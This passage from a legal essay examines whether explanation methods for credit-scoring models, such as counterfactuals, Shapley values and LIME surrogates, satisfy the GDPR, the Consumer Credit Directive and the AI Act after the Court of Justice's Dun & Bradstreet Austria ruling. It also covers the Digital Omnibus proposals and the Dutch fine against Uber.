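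The Court held that a controller who believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person who requested it may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled this incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state can't decide the outcome of the weighing in advance. CK could still see only part of the information.

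The Austrian judges had also asked whether she must be able to verify the explanation, since a controller could otherwise make one up. The Court gave her no general way to do this. It said that another part of Article 15 lets her check her personal data, and that the agency had to explain how it reached the result it actually used. A false explanation is therefore unlawful, but she may be unable to detect it.

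The expert's list of scores would have helped only a little if it contained few people like her. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found the same difficulty with auditing explanations from a list of decisions. But the GDPR entitles an authority to all the information it needs for its work, so it could presumably check a counterfactual by having the lender run the model on the altered application.

### When a person makes the final decision

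If a loan officer forms her own view and treats the score as one piece of evidence among several, the GDPR's right may not apply. Two newer laws cover many of these cases, as the table shows.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
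| Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), Article 18(8) | Assessments of creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

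The directive also lets consumers express their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and member states must apply its rules from 20 November 2026.

Article 86 puts the duty on the organisation that uses the AI system, here the lender. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the decision with a model's help.

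It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The original date was 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the AI Act by adopting the AI part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, which suggests that it kept its original date. But it only covers high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, a point no court has decided.

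France and Hungary went further and wrote an explicit right to an explanation of automated decisions into national law (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025, *The explanation dialogues*). In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons.

### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty in this area is the Dutch data protection authority's €824,990,000 fine against Uber, which the European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine was for the automated decisions themselves, not for a bad explanation method. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or customer ratings that were too low, and had permanently closed some accounts after persistently low ratings. The case began with complaints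 from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022.

The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and hadn't told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine. Even if the fine stands, it won't establish whether Shapley values or a counterfactual would have been an adequate explanation. But the case does show that a company can break the law without that question arising.

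### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Another part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that it sets out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right with exceptions. Under the proposal, an automated decision could also be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The change would make it easier for lenders to refuse applications without human review. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

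The member states negotiate their position in the Council of the EU, and their drafts have changed repeatedly. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a text that seemed to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, also kept Article 22 in the form of a right. But its preamble kept the part of the proposal that matters most to lenders, saying that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also make.

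Two more drafts followed, on 3 September and 2 October (European Law Blog, *A Tempting Shortcut*). The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It is unclear whether that position keeps the May wording on Article 22. The summaries of its GDPR provisions by the Society for Computers & Law and Lewis Silkin (*Digital Rulebook*, 2026) don't mention the article.

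The European Parliament may want something different. In June, a draft by two of the Parliament's committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The two institutions will start negotiating once the Parliament has agreed its position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until they pass a new law, the present Article 22 applies.

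The May draft did not amend Article 15(1)(h), so it would have changed when a lender may automate a refusal but not what the lender must then explain. A separate change could affect explanations more directly. People request explanations from the controller, and the Commission wanted to let controllers refuse requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. A lender might have used this against an applicant gathering evidence for a discrimination claim. Lewis Silkin describes a narrower rule in the Council's October text, which requires the controller to demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example in a series of near-identical requests sent only to cause harm. An applicant who wants to contest her refusal should be safe under this rule, since the Court regards contesting decisions as the main purpose of the information.

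### Does a counterfactual meet the standard?

Paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives lenders a legal reason to offer the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues recommended in 2017. A correct counterfactual is also true of the model the lender actually used.

But the Court said only that a national court *could* find this kind of information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. The Court also said that the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. An applicant can't tell from a statement about debt that the lender also considered her income and job security.

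The lender could fix this by giving one counterfactual for each input. Even then, she wouldn't know that job security earns points only in combination with income. It is arguable whether this counts as one of the "principles" that the lender must explain, but it seems important enough to include, and the lender could explain it in one sentence.

The Court's phrase about the extent to which a variation would have changed the result may also call for more than the nearest approval. For debt, the lender could give the applicant a short table:

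| Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (recorded) | 15 | Refused |
| 0.8 | 18 | Refused |
| 0.6 | 21 | Approved |
| 0.4 | 24 | Approved |

This gives her much more information than a single counterfactual, and it is just as easy to check. It would also reveal odd behaviour, such as a score that falls when somebody pays off a little debt. Tables like this, together with a complete list of the inputs, are probably the safest way for a lender to satisfy the judgment with a model that nobody can interpret. That conclusion rests on the wording, since the Court of Justice left the question to national courts.

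### Do attributions meet it?

Shapley values fit paragraph 62 less well because they don't reliably show how the result would change if the data varied, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved for complex models. An applicant who read them as advice could make her position worse.

An attribution might still tell her which data the lender used. But depending on how the method removes features, it can give a nonzero score to an input that the model ignores, such as her postcode, or a score of zero to one that the model relies on. She might then complain about the use of data that the lender didn't use, or overlook data that it did. A plain list of the model's inputs would avoid both mistakes.

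The AI Act's phrase "main elements of the decision" seems to fit a ranking of features better. However, the decision under Article 86 may be a loan officer's. If she refused the application because of something in an interview, the main element was not in the model's input, and no attribution of the score can reveal it. An attribution can help to describe the system's role, but somebody still has to ask the loan officer for her reasons.

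Heat maps would probably satisfy the law least well. Suppose a company's software rejects a photograph that a customer sent to prove her identity. A map that highlights her eyes would show her where the evidence was, but not whether the problem was her glasses, the lighting or a mismatch with her passport, so she could hardly use it to contest the rejection.

### Was the surrogate "actually applied"?

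LIME, by contrast, takes its explanation from a second model. The equally weighted LIME fit, for example, gave the applicant the wrong score. If the lender presented that weighted sum as its scoring method, it would be describing a procedure it never used.

The facts of the Austrian case support a strict view. What the agency told CK about equal weighting didn't seem to match the profiling that led to her rejection, and the Court of Justice required an explanation of the result the agency actually used. A surrogate that gives a different score from the lender's model has a similar defect, even if the lender offers it in good faith.

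The opposing argument is that the Court also wants explanations to be simple. It cites guidelines under which controllers should find simple ways to describe the rationale or criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the whole algorithm. Every simple description of a complicated model leaves things out, as Freiesleben and König point out in defence of explanation methods. If approximation were unlawful, a lender that used a large network might be unable to comply at all. Rudin would accept that conclusion and tell the lender to use a readable model. The judgment doesn't require lenders to do that, but it makes no exception for complex models.

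One way to reconcile the two requirements is to allow omissions but not errors. "Your debt lowered your score" leaves out nearly everything about the formula but is true of it. "We add 20 points for income and 10 for job security" is false, however well the surrogate fits overall. On this reading, a lender may use LIME to find possible reasons if it then checks each statement by running the real model. No court has decided whether a surrogate's weights can satisfy Article 15(1)(h), and a judge might accept an approximation if the lender clearly labelled it as one and reported its error.

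### What legal experts made of the explanations

State and colleagues showed people who work on AI and law several kinds of explanation, using a bank's automated credit decisions as the example. The explanations included Shapley values from SHAP and contrastive examples, which show a similar applicant who got the opposite result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six interviews.

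The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. They had mixed views on compliance, and the researchers couldn't say that any of the methods satisfied the GDPR. The experts judged an explanation mainly by whether it would help someone exercise her rights, which is the purpose the Court of Justice also emphasised.

The study had too few participants to settle which method lawyers prefer. The researchers also designed it while the AI Act was still a draft, before the Court's ruling in CK. An expert who had read paragraph 62 of that ruling might now rate contrastive examples more highly. But if specialists in AI and law struggled with these explanations, most loan applicants will too, and the Court requires an explanation that the person can understand.

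State and colleagues assume that a person can contest a decision only if she knows its reasons, its logic and its normative basis, meaning the rules or standards supposed to justify it. None of the methods can supply a normative basis. Each could show that the lender penalises debt, but only the lender can explain why it considers 15 points per unit a fair penalty. Górski's demand for a legal justification concerns the same gap. The official guidelines from 2018 don't fill it. In their example of good practice, the lender tells a refused applicant that it regularly tests its scoring methods to keep them fair, which may reassure her but gives her nothing to dispute.

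### Who chooses the explanation?

The lender and the applicant also want different things from an explanation. This was the main objection Bordt, Finck and colleagues raised in their 2022 paper, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They argued that the provider of an explanation often has interests opposed to the recipient's, and that post-hoc methods leave the provider so much choice that the methods can't achieve what the law intends. State and colleagues also discuss problems that can arise when controllers and data subjects have different interests.

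The loan example supports this, because the lender could choose among several counterfactuals and sets of Shapley values without saying anything false. The Court requires "relevant information", which might rule out the most evasive choices, but it hasn't said that a controller must give the explanation most useful to the person asking.

The objection is weaker if the applicant chooses which changes to test. The lender would then run the model on those changes and report the results. A lender that wanted to hide something would have to lie, and an authority could catch the lie by running the model again.

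This would conflict with protecting trade secrets. The applicant already knows that she scored 15. Suppose she asks what she would score with no debt and is told 30, then asks what she would score with no job security and is told −5. If she knew the general form of the formula, she could work out all three coefficients. Each answer would reveal far less about a network with hundreds of inputs, but a competitor could send many questions. The lender could limit the number of questions, or say only whether each altered application would succeed. If it still objected, it would have to take its objection to an authority or a court, as the Austrian credit agency must.
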